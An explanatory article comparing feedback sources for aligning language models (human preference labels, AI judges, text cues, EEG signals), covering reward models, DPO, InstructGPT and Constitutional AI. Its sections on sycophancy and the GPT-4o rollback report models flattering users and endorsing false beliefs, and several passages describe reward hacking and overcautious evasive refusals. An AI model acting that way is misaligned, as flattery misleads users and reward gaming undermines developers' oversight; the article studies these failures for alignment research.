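# Comparing feedback sources for language-model alignment: human preferences, AI labels, text cues and brain signals

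## What is a feedback source, and where does it enter training?

Aligning a language model means fitting its outputs to what people want from it. Developers first train a large language model on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) observed in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that a larger model can still produce untruthful, toxic or unhelpful text, because continuing a web page is a different objective from carrying out a user's request. Developers therefore add a training stage that uses evidence about the quality of the model's outputs to steer its behaviour. A feedback source is whoever or whatever supplies that evidence.

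Feedback for aligning a language model can come from four main sources. People can compare the model's answers, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or another model can compare them, as in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Developers of empathetic dialogue systems use text cues, which are signs of emotion or satisfaction in what the user writes. A system can also record signals from the user's brain and body, for instance with electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) or with light that measures blood oxygen in the outer brain (functional near-infrared spectroscopy, or fNIRS). The evidence for these sources is very uneven. Researchers have run large controlled studies of human and AI labels, but they have studied emotion in text mostly with simulated users and brain signals mostly in small laboratory experiments.

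### One prompt through the loop

Suppose a user writes, "They turned me down for a job I really wanted. Can you help me reply?" The model produces two candidates. Reply A offers a sentence of sympathy, then a short note thanking the employer and asking what was missing from the application. Reply B lists ten tips for a better CV. Someone or something reacts to these replies, and software turns the reaction into a label or score, which is used to change either the model or the next reply. For arithmetic or computer code, a program can check the answer and supply the score. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) discusses this approach as verifiable rewards. No program can check whether a disappointed applicant's letter is good, so the evidence has to come from a judgment or a reaction.

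In RLHF, the person judging a response is usually a stranger to the user who wrote the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. For the job applicant, the feedback would be a preference label, "A over B", from someone who read her message later and had to guess what she wanted. The researchers acknowledged that labelers could misread a user's intention because they had not written the prompts themselves.

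RLAIF keeps the same form of record but uses a model instead of a contractor to choose the better reply. The model receives a prompt that describes a good response and presents both replies. In an example from the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026), the prompt's criteria are courtesy, clarity and concision, and the judge model picks between a polite and a flippant answer to a customer whose parcel is late. The output is a letter, A or B, but software can also read the probability that the judge model assigned to each letter, so the applicant's record might be "A, with probability 0.8". The label depends heavily on the wording of the instructions, and a prompt whose only criterion was practical career advice could easily reverse it.

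A text cue comes from the applicant's next message. "Thanks, that's just what I needed" is easy to classify, but "I still feel awful" is harder because her sadness may be about the rejection rather than the reply. She has also normally seen only one reply, so her message doesn't compare A with B.

A brain recording would require her to wear a sensor while reading. A decoder, which is a trained classifier, then converts the recorded voltage traces into an estimate. In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) used a 64-channel EEG system and reduced each reaction to a single number, the probability that the viewer was satisfied. They did not try to decode what the viewer wanted changed because they considered decoding open-ended thought still unreliable. In the job example, such a system might detect that reply B had disappointed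 the applicant, but not that the CV tips were the problem.

### Source, goal and sensor

The usual names for the four approaches refer to different kinds of things, so the approaches are not simply rival methods. RLHF and RLAIF each refer to a source of judgments (people or an AI model) and the training method that uses them (reinforcement learning). Empathetic-dialogue training refers to a goal, a model that responds well to feelings, and uses text as its evidence. Neurophysiological feedback refers to a type of sensor, such as an EEG cap, and using one does not imply a particular training method, or any training.

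Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, made a similar distinction for learning agents in general. They treat the medium of feedback as one design decision, alongside whether to interpret the feedback as a number or a category, whether to train a model that predicts it, and where to insert it in the learning algorithm. Their media are explicit feedback, which a person gives directly, for example by pushing a button; implicit feedback, which comes from social cues such as facial expression or tone of voice; and intrinsic feedback, which comes from biological signals such as brain activity or heart rate.

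*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) uses "implicit" more loosely, for evidence that a system gathers without asking, including mouse movements, gaze and follow-up messages. This looser sense is more useful for comparing sources because it separates feedback that people give on purpose (explicit) from feedback that a system infers from behaviour or bodily reactions (implicit). Implicit feedback is of practical interest because explicit feedback is scarce. Chang and colleagues cite a figure that only 1–3% of users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

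Their experiment also shows how sensor data can feed an ordinary training method. Crowd workers asked questions on topics of their choice and read answers from language models, often two side by side, while a website logged the mouse position and, through the webcam, the estimated point of gaze about ten times a second. The workers also stated which answer they preferred. A classifier that used the mouse and gaze features predicted these preferences with 64% accuracy, against 55% for a reward model that used only the text. The team then trained eight language models on the predicted preferences, and response quality improved by nearly three times as much as it did with the text-only predictions. This improvement is useful, but the classifier still gets more than a third of the pairs wrong, compared with half for random guessing.

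Implicit feedback can reduce the number of questions that users must answer later, but someone must first give explicit answers to train the model that interprets it. The mouse-trace classifier was trained on preferences that the workers had stated explicitly. In the EEG study, Zhang and colleagues asked each participant to rate every image "Satisfied" or "Unsatisfied" and trained the decoder on those ratings.

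The categories can also overlap. A developer who wants an empathetic model can hire people to compare replies for empathy, or use a judge model to check the user's next message for signs of relief. If the user had read two replies, a decoder's output could also serve as a preference label.

### From a choice to a score

A label such as "A over B" cannot directly train a model that must handle prompts and replies nobody has judged. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for paired comparisons. It gives each reply a numerical score, r, and derives the probability of a preference from the difference between the scores:

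P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If reply A has a score of 1.2 and reply B a score of 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69. The formula therefore gives a 69% probability that a labeler will choose A. The loss, which penalizes poor predictions, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the labeler's actual choice. If the labeler chooses A, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the labeler chooses B, it is −log 0.31, or 1.17.

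The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give exactly the same probability. Because a score has no meaning in isolation, Ouyang and colleagues had to choose a zero point. They shifted the scores until answers written by their labelers averaged zero. The formula also assumes that people's preferences among replies to a prompt fit on one scale, so it cannot represent a group of judges who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It also does not distinguish a single judge who wavers from a population in which 69% firmly prefer sympathy and 31% firmly prefer CV tips. Both can produce a probability of 0.69, although they call for different products.

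A reward model is a network that learns to produce these scores. Developers commonly start from a language model and replace its final, token-predicting layer with one that outputs a single number for the whole prompt and reply. For each training pair, the network scores both replies, the formula gives a probability, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. This widens the gap when the chosen reply scores higher and closes or reverses it when the chosen reply scores lower. Ranking several responses at once reduces the labeling effort, since a ranking of four yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36. After training, the reward model can score a single new reply without any further judgment.

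AI labels enter training at the same point and are used in the same calculation. Sources that react to one reply at a time need a different method. Xiao and Zhu describe pointwise training, in which the reward model learns to predict a given rating by minimizing the squared error between the predicted and actual scores. A brain signal decoded as "satisfied" or a grateful follow-up message could be used this way. Xiao and Zhu object that different judges may give similar replies inconsistent scores, and a model that fits absolute scores learns the inconsistency. This problem is probably worse for physiological signals, which vary from person to person.

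### From a score to a changed model

The next step is policy optimization. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that selects actions, and here it is the language model being trained. Srivastava and Aggarwal describe the situation as the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action as the choice of the next token. In each round, the policy generates a reply to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO), changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely.

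Left alone, this procedure goes wrong. The reward model is only an estimate, and it is accurate only for text that resembles its training data. If labelers tended to choose sympathetic replies, the reward model may assign an even higher score to three paragraphs of condolence with no letter in them, and the optimizer will find such text. Researchers call this overoptimization or reward hacking. The standard remedy is a penalty for drifting from the starting model, so that the quantity to maximize becomes

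r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

In this expression x is the prompt, y is the reply, π(y|x) is the probability of the reply under the current policy, and π₀(y|x) is its probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. The number β sets how strongly drift from the reference model is penalized. Suppose training has made reply A twenty times as likely as it was at the start. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.3, which reduces A's score from 1.2 to 0.9. Averaged over the policy's replies, the logarithmic term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is reliable. It also preserves variety, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization*, because without it the policy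 can collapse onto a few high-scoring replies.

The same paper showed how to drop the separate reward model. The penalized objective has an exact solution, in which each reply's probability is its original probability times e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. A smaller β lets the reward shift the policy further from the starting model. If A and B were the only possible replies and the starting model produced them equally often, the best policy would produce A 69% of the time with β = 1 and more than 99.9% of the time with β = 0.1.

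Rafailov and colleagues then read the solution backwards. If a reward determines the best policy, a policy also determines the reward for which it is best, and this reward is β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Computing the extra term would require a sum over every possible reply, which is hopeless in practice. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

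loss = −log σ( β log[π(A|x) / π₀(A|x)] − β log[π(B|x) / π₀(B|x)] )

For prompt x, A is the reply the judge chose and B is the one the judge rejected. The symbols π, π₀, β and σ have the same meanings as before, and training averages the loss over all the labelled pairs. At the start, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both logarithms are zero, the implied probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, then with β = 0.1 the loss falls only to about 0.63, so training continues to push the policy in the same direction. Each update raises the probability of the chosen reply and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the current policy orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. The loss still penalises drift, and *A Survey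 of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that this constraint enters implicitly, through the reference model.

DPO thus changes the training method without restricting the feedback source. The labels may come from contractors, a judge model or, as in the mouse-and-gaze experiment, a classifier of behaviour. DPO is simpler than PPO, but in its basic form it learns only from a fixed set of pairs. PPO generates new replies throughout training and, Xiao and Zhu argue, can find solutions that are not in the data.

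### Changing the reply instead of the model

PPO and DPO both update the model's weights, and the change persists for every later user. If the applicant's feedback entered training at all, it would mostly benefit people who lose their jobs later. Response-time adaptation instead leaves the weights alone and changes only the current reply or prompt.

The EEG system of Zhang and colleagues works in this second way, with images in place of letters. An image generator produces a picture from a text prompt, and the decoder estimates the viewer's satisfaction from the EEG recording. If the estimate is at least 0.5, the system accepts the picture. Otherwise, a second model receives the original prompt, the current prompt and the picture, critiques the picture and rewrites the prompt, and the generator tries again. This repeats until the estimate reaches 0.5 or the system reaches a fixed number of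 attempts. The parameters of the generator and the rewriting model don't change. The rewriting model has to work out what to improve, because the brain signal provides only a yes or a no.

Feedback sources other than brain signals can also be used to adapt replies at response time. For example, a system can use a reward model trained on human labels for best-of-N sampling, in which the language model generates several replies and the system returns the one with the highest score. Developers can also fine-tune the language model on those top-scoring replies, which updates its weights. The same source can therefore change either the reply a user gets or the model's weights, so the source and what its feedback changes need to be examined separately.

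A comparison of sources therefore has to cover several dimensions. Sources differ in the kind of information they provide, which may be a ranking of replies, a score for one reply, an emotion, or a voltage trace that needs a decoder. They also differ in timing, since a contractor's ranking arrives long after the applicant has closed the window, while an EEG response arises as she reads. Other differences are what the feedback changes and what equipment it requires, from an ordinary keyboard to a cap of electrodes. The comparison also has to cover who gives the feedback and whom the resulting system serves. Ouyang and colleagues describe their model as aligned to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labelers and researchers, rather than to human values at large. Zhang and colleagues designed their interface for people with speech or motor impairments, who may have clear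 preferences but no easy way to type them, but recorded ten healthy participants with an average age of 21.5.

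## What do human preference judgments teach a model?

Human preference judgments teach a model which replies a particular group of annotators chose, given the options and instructions they had. The best-documented early case is InstructGPT, a family of models that Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI built from GPT-3 and described in 2022. The models are now obsolete, but Srivastava and Aggarwal still present their training sequence as the usual recipe for RLHF, in which the model learns to imitate human demonstrations before reward modelling and policy optimization begin.

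### What the annotator records and what training keeps

InstructGPT's annotators saw a prompt and one output at a time. They rated each output from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it ignored the instruction, made things up or gave harmful advice. They then ranked all the outputs for that prompt, with ties allowed. The researchers trained the reward model only on the rankings, leaving out the ties.

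A ranking doesn't record how much better one reply is than another. An annotator might rate the sympathetic reply to the rejected job applicant 6 and the list of CV tips 5, or rate them 7 and 2. Both judgments become "A over B", so the loss treats them identically. The ranking also doesn't record why the annotator chose reply A, which may have been because it was kind, because it was short, or because it contained the letter the applicant had asked for. If kind replies in the training data also tend to be short, the reward model can't tell which quality annotators preferred. The annotators also didn't know who would read a reply, or in what product. Ouyang and colleagues point out that a business customer might want users to spend as long as possible on its platform, which the users may not want.

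The instructions annotators receive partly determine which answers they prefer. OpenAI told its annotators to look for outputs that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and explained each term with examples. For instance, a good answer to a question with a false premise should reject the premise rather than call the matter unclear. Annotators put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they judged the finished models. The reward model therefore learned from judgments that weighed these qualities somewhat differently from the final evaluation.

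### InstructGPT's results and the rate of agreement

The InstructGPT project used about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations, 33,000 prompts with ranked outputs, and 31,000 unlabelled prompts for reinforcement learning. The rankings yield between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before ties are removed. Annotators preferred the resulting 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-size GPT-3. On tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text, InstructGPT invented information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It did not score better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias.

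The annotators who produced the training data agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. A separate group, hired without a screening test, agreed slightly more often, at 77.3%, even though the first group had been selected partly for agreeing with the researchers' own rankings. The reward models came close to these rates, predicting the choices of annotators in their training data with 72.4% accuracy and those of other annotators with 69.6%.

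An agreement rate near 73%, like a single reward score, cannot show whether annotators are inconsistent or firmly disagree with one another. Ignoring ties, the rate would be about the same if every annotator sided with the majority about 84% of the time on every pair, or if annotators were unanimous on 45% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest. More labels would correct for occasional slips but would only confirm a real split. InstructGPT's data could seldom show which was happening because most comparisons had only one labeller, to save money. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that training toward the average annotator may be wrong where people disagree for good reasons. They suggest that when a text mainly affects a minority group, the judgments of annotators from that group might deserve more weight.

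### Errors that annotators cannot check

Annotators can reward accuracy only when they can recognize it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested this with 266 misconceptions. For each one, they prepared a truthful reply that explained the mistake and a false reply that agreed with the misconception. To make the false replies as persuasive as possible, they generated 4,096 candidates for each and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five crowd workers then judged each pair without access to the internet or fact-checking tools. The workers usually chose the truthful reply, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. When they chose the false reply, a well-written argument probably persuaded them rather than flattery, since they did not hold the misconceptions themselves.

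The reward model that Anthropic had used to train its assistant Claude 2 showed a similar weakness. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the false reply above a correction with an explanation 45% of the time. A correction without an explanation lost to the false reply in 95% of all cases. The test is deliberately hard because the false replies were picked from thousands of drafts. Ordinary models don't select their replies this way, but optimization against a reward model performs a similar search.

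Annotators who can't check a reply's content have to judge it by visible features such as length and tone. A long answer looks thorough, and a firm one sounds informed. If annotators prefer long or firm answers for these reasons even slightly more often than not, the reward model learns to give higher scores to length or confidence itself. Instructions to annotators can replace this bias with the opposite one. OpenAI had told its annotators to reward humility about uncertain facts, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was why InstructGPT hedged on simple questions. For example, when asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome.

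### How optimization enlarges a small bias

A slight bias in the labels can become a large one in the policy, because the best policy under the penalized objective weights each reply by e^(r/β). Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived from this how often any unwanted trait appears after training. For a trait that a reply either has or lacks, in this case agreement with a user's false belief, the change in its frequency is

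p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the share of agreeing replies before training, m₁ and m₀ are the average values of e^(r/β) among agreeing and correcting replies, and Z is its average over all replies. Suppose the starting model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time, and the reward model scores every agreeing reply 0.5 higher than every correction. With β = 0.5, the best policy agrees about 40% of the time. With β = 0.1, it agrees 97% of the time. If corrections scored higher instead, optimization would reduce agreement. A starting model that never agreed would still never agree after training. Because the exponential gives extra weight to high scores, a few agreeing replies with very high scores can increase agreement even when corrections score higher on average.

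Under the Bradley–Terry model, the direction of the reward gap depends on the average log-odds that annotators choose an agreeing reply over a correction, not on how many pairs each type of reply wins. A few strong rejections of a falsehood can therefore outweigh many mild preferences for agreeing with it. For example, if annotators choose the agreeing reply 55% of the time in nine pairs and 5% of the time in a tenth, agreement wins nine of the ten pairs. But the log-odds are +0.2 for each win and −2.9 for the loss, so the average is slightly negative and the reward favours correction.

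Shapira and colleagues measured how often real reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction. They added a user's wrong suggestion to factual questions, had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each prompt, and scored the replies with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then sampled several ordinary replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Larger samples produced more sycophancy on the prompts where agreeing replies had scored higher and less on the others, as the theory predicts. Because the model was instructed to agree or correct in the first measurement, the result shows which replies the reward models score higher, but not how often a model agrees with a mistake without being told to.

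Sharma and colleagues tested whether the Claude 2 reward model prefers truthful replies to sycophantic ones. They instructed a model to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 replies to each of the hardest misconceptions, and had the reward model pick the best. About 75% of its picks endorsed the misconception. The figure would have been about 25% if it had picked a truthful reply whenever there was one, so it often ranked a sycophantic reply above a truthful one. The reward model's effects were mixed elsewhere. With an ordinary model, picking the best of more replies (up to 32) reduced two kinds of sycophancy. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to praise arguments that users said they liked and to repeat users' mistakes about who had written a poem.

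The KL penalty limits such drift but does not correct flaws in the reward. InstructGPT's scores on several public language tests fell during reinforcement learning. When Ouyang and colleagues strengthened the penalty, the reward fell substantially and scores on two of the tests still did not fully recover. Mixing in some of the original next-token training worked better.

### Do people prefer agreement to truth?

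Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval at the expense of accuracy or good judgment. The evidence that human labels encourage it began with an analysis of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of crowd workers' comparisons. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of replies in terms of 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more empathetic, and fitted a statistical model to predict the workers' choices from those features. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which reply workers chose. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen, but no single feature had an effect of more than about six percentage points on that probability.

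Agreeing with a user is often right, however, so counting all agreement as a fault would overstate the problem. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore judged whether each user's claim was valid before deciding whether a reply should have challenged it. Their automated grader rated replies on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and it matched human verdicts on inappropriate agreement about 92% of the time. They applied it to HH-RLHF, to votes from the website Chatbot Arena, and to Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture diverse values. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred reply was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

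| Dataset | Who judged | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers in the role of user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of the site | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% | −2.3% |

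These results weaken the claim that models learn to flatter simply because annotators like flattery. The preference for agreement is modest and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. It also varies greatly with the setting. On mistaken claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable reply by a wide margin, while Community Alignment's annotators leaned slightly the other way. A gap as small as 1.5% is hard to interpret when the grader makes errors, although two other graders also found that the gap was smallest in that dataset.

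Shapira and colleagues conjecture that labels are more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because people tend to favour replies that match their own beliefs. This could explain part of the difference. Chatbot Arena collects its labels this way, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to test the conjecture.

Personal advice is harder to assess because there is seldom a correct answer. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a benchmark for "social sycophancy", compared preferred and rejected replies to 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. The preferred replies were more emotionally validating and less direct, but no more likely to accept the user's framing, which suggests that annotators rewarded warmth and tact but not one-sidedness. *FIGS* (2026) objects that ELEPHANT counts warmth itself as sycophancy. Replies that the FIGS researchers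 made deliberately cold passed ELEPHANT's scales, but most failed a separate check for appropriate validation. By ELEPHANT's standard, a sentence of sympathy for the rejected applicant would count against reply A.

Experiments with users give a clearer reason for concern. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered studies with 1,604 participants in total. In one, people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who used a sycophantic version were 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship than those who used a non-sycophantic one. They also trusted the chatbot more and rated its replies 9% higher in quality. In the other study, which used written scenarios, quality ratings were also 9% higher, and the effects on judgment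 were larger. A rating collected at the end of such a chat would record the user's satisfaction but not her reduced willingness to repair the relationship.

Preference labels are not the only possible cause of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, which suggests that earlier training also contributes. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) applies ELEPHANT's scales to checkpoints from three training pipelines, but sycophancy in the base models is difficult to measure because only 15–48% of their replies were coherent and relevant, compared with more than 90% for most later checkpoints. Context also affects sycophancy after training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points.

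### Thumbs-up data and the GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the company had noticed the problem and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the behavior to too much focus on short-term feedback.

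OpenAI gave a fuller account on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thought that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also thought that user feedback had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

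An invented example shows how a useful signal can lead a model to favor flattery. Suppose the primary reward gives a frank reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while a reward trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings gives them 0.2 and 0.9. If the ratings reward carries 30% of the total weight, the frank reply scores higher, 0.76 to 0.69. At 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, even though neither reward has changed and no one decided to reward flattery.

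Thumbs data have further weaknesses. The person rating the response is the one whose opinion or conduct is under discussion, a situation Shapira and colleagues warn about in their conjecture. The few users who give ratings may also differ from the rest. But the rollback does not prove that thumbs data caused the problem. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave neither the weights nor a comparison with a model trained without the new signal.

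The same kind of feedback also misled OpenAI when it checked the new model before release. In a small trial, users seemed to like the model, and the standard evaluations looked good. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and released the model because users seemed to like it.

### Remedies and their measured effects

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let behavioural problems block a launch even when user trials look good, and to give more weight to expert testers. These measures are meant to catch a bad reward after training. In an earlier statement, OpenAI also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which would change the reward itself. It reported no results in either announcement.

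There is little evidence that choosing annotators more carefully improves feedback. The GPT-4o testers noticed what the user trial missed, but that is only one case. InstructGPT's screened annotators agreed with one another no more than the unscreened group did, although agreement is a poor measure of accuracy because people can make the same mistake. Sharma and colleagues conclude from their results on the hard misconceptions that non-expert labels alone may not eliminate sycophancy.

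There is somewhat more evidence for better instructions, at least when the reward model receives them. Sharma and colleagues placed a short exchange before each conversation in which the user asked for truthful answers, then scored the replies with the unchanged Claude 2 reward model. Selecting replies by these scores consistently produced less sycophancy than selecting by the ordinary scores, though it still did much worse than the perfect selector. For human annotators, the contrast between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment suggests that the task and the choice of people matter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend using broader annotator pools and reweighting the data, so that pressure to agree isn't concentrated where users need correction, but they did not train a model on the reweighted data.

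Developers can also add a second reward that targets sycophancy directly. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty whenever a reply endorses a false belief, and they derive the smallest penalty that keeps agreement from rising above its level before training. In the example with a reward gap of 0.5, this penalty is 0.5 and agreement stays at 20%. They did not test this minimal penalty in training, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a simpler penalty of the same form reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection. The method needs a reliable detector of agreement, and a model may learn during training to endorse false beliefs in ways the detector misses.

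Assisted evaluation would instead give annotators search tools, a model's critique or a debate between models. It addresses the cause most directly because it helps people check what they are judging. Sharma and colleagues recommend it but deliberately withheld such help from their crowd workers, so their results measure how hard it is to judge unaided and don't show how much assistance would help.

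## Can another language model supply the labels?

A language model can supply preference labels, and in the main controlled comparison people liked the resulting models about as much as models trained on human labels. RLAIF, which replaces human annotators with a judge model, lets developers change the labeling criteria without hiring people to relabel the data. But because the same judge labels the whole dataset, its mistakes recur throughout.

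### From a judging prompt to a soft label

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) used general-purpose models as judges, with no extra training for the task. The judge's prompt contains the instructions, the text, the two candidate replies and sometimes worked examples. It ends with an unfinished line such as "Preferred Response=", so that the judge's next token should be 1 or 2.

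Software reads the probabilities the judge assigns to the tokens "1" and "2", then rescales them to sum to one because the judge leaves some probability for other tokens. If "1" has a probability of 0.60 and "2" has 0.15, the first reply scores 0.8. This is a soft label, whereas a hard label would record only that the first reply won.

The order of the replies can change the verdict, which is called position bias. Lee and colleagues showed pairs of summaries to three judges in both orders. The largest judge chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so in 56%. The researchers therefore ran every pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities. In the job applicant example, if a judge gives the sympathetic reply, A, a probability of 0.9 when it comes first and 0.7 when it comes second, the label is 0.8. If a judge gives 0.95 to whichever reply comes first,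 the label is 0.5. Averaging has removed the bias, but the label carries no information about which reply is better.

The judge can also reason before it answers, a technique called chain of thought. It writes an explanation of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses, which software adds to the prompt before asking for the choice. Lee and colleagues compared prompts by how often the judge agreed with a human annotator. The best prompts reached 78.0% for summaries, 69.1% for helpfulness and 72.1% for harmlessness, only one to three points above the plainest prompt. Worked examples helped only with harmlessness. The judge's size mattered more than the prompt, and agreement on summaries fell to 62.7% with the smallest judge. Human annotators had agreed with one another on 73–77% of that summary dataset, but the researchers tested the judge only on pairs where the annotator had been confident,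 which favors the judge in this comparison.

The reward model then learns from the soft label p, the probability that A is better, with a slightly extended version of the usual loss:

loss = −p log σ(r_A − r_B) − (1 − p) log σ(r_B − r_A)

With p = 1, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, which keeps falling as the gap between the scores widens. With p = 0.8, the loss is lowest at a gap of log 4, or about 1.39, and rises if the gap widens further. A soft label therefore gives the reward model a target for the size of the gap as well as its direction. That target depends on the judge's confidence, which may not match how strongly people prefer one reply. Lee and colleagues describe this step as a form of distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's judgments.

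### Constitutional AI: written principles for harm

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) had earlier used AI labels to train an assistant at Anthropic. The researchers started with a model that RLHF had made helpful but not harmless. They wrote a "constitution" made up of 16 short principles about harm for each of two training stages.

In the supervised stage, the model edits its own replies. In one example, a user asks for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. Software then prompts the model to criticize this reply under one of the principles and rewrite it, and the new reply advises against the break-in. The researchers did this four times for each of about 183,000 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, drawing a principle at random each time. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions, along with ordinary helpful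 replies. The first revision almost always removed most of the harmful content. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and leaving them out made little difference to the harmlessness scores of large models.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the fine-tuned model writes two replies to each prompt, and a judge picks the less harmful one under a randomly chosen principle. Under one principle, the judge picks the reply that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to say. The researchers trained a single reward model on about 183,000 of the judge's labels and 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness. Constitutional AI therefore replaced human labels for harm but kept them for helpfulness.

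Soft labels worked much better than hard ones when the judge answered directly. When it reasoned first, its explanation usually settled on one reply, so its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues got better results by limiting the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6. A label of 0.98 trains the reward model toward a score gap of 3.9 between the two replies, compared with only 0.4 for a label of 0.6. Without this limit, the trained model learned to give more extreme replies. Training for too long also led to reward hacking, in which the model gave overly harsh answers and added stock reassurances to its replies to most hostile prompts.

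Crowd workers judged the resulting models less harmful than RLHF models of similar helpfulness. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the label source. When Anthropic collected its human labels for harm, it asked workers only to choose the more harmless reply, which probably rewarded evasions such as "I can't answer that". In the final test, it told workers to prefer a reply that explained its objection over an equally harmless evasion, so they judged the RLHF models by a different standard from the one used for those models' training labels.

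A short list of principles is easier to inspect than tens of thousands of private labels, but someone still has to choose the principles. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that they chose theirs in an ad hoc way for research, and they think a larger group of stakeholders should rewrite them.

### Letting the judge score replies during training

As training changes the policy, its replies become less like the examples the reward model was trained on, so the reward model's scores become less reliable. Lee and colleagues call this staleness. Their direct version of RLAIF avoids it by having the judge rate each new reply from 1 to 10 during training, without a reward model. The score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. If the judge gives 6 a probability of 0.2, 7 a probability of 0.5 and 8 a probability of 0.3, the score is 7.1. The score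 is then rescaled to lie between −1 and 1 and used as the reward.

Human raters preferred the direct version's summaries to those of a supervised baseline 74% of the time. They preferred them to summaries from an RLAIF model that used the same small judge with a reward model 60% of the time, or 56% after adjusting for length. However, the direct version has to run the judge on every reply the policy generates, while ordinary RLAIF runs it only once to label the dataset. Lee and colleagues used the small judge to save computation.

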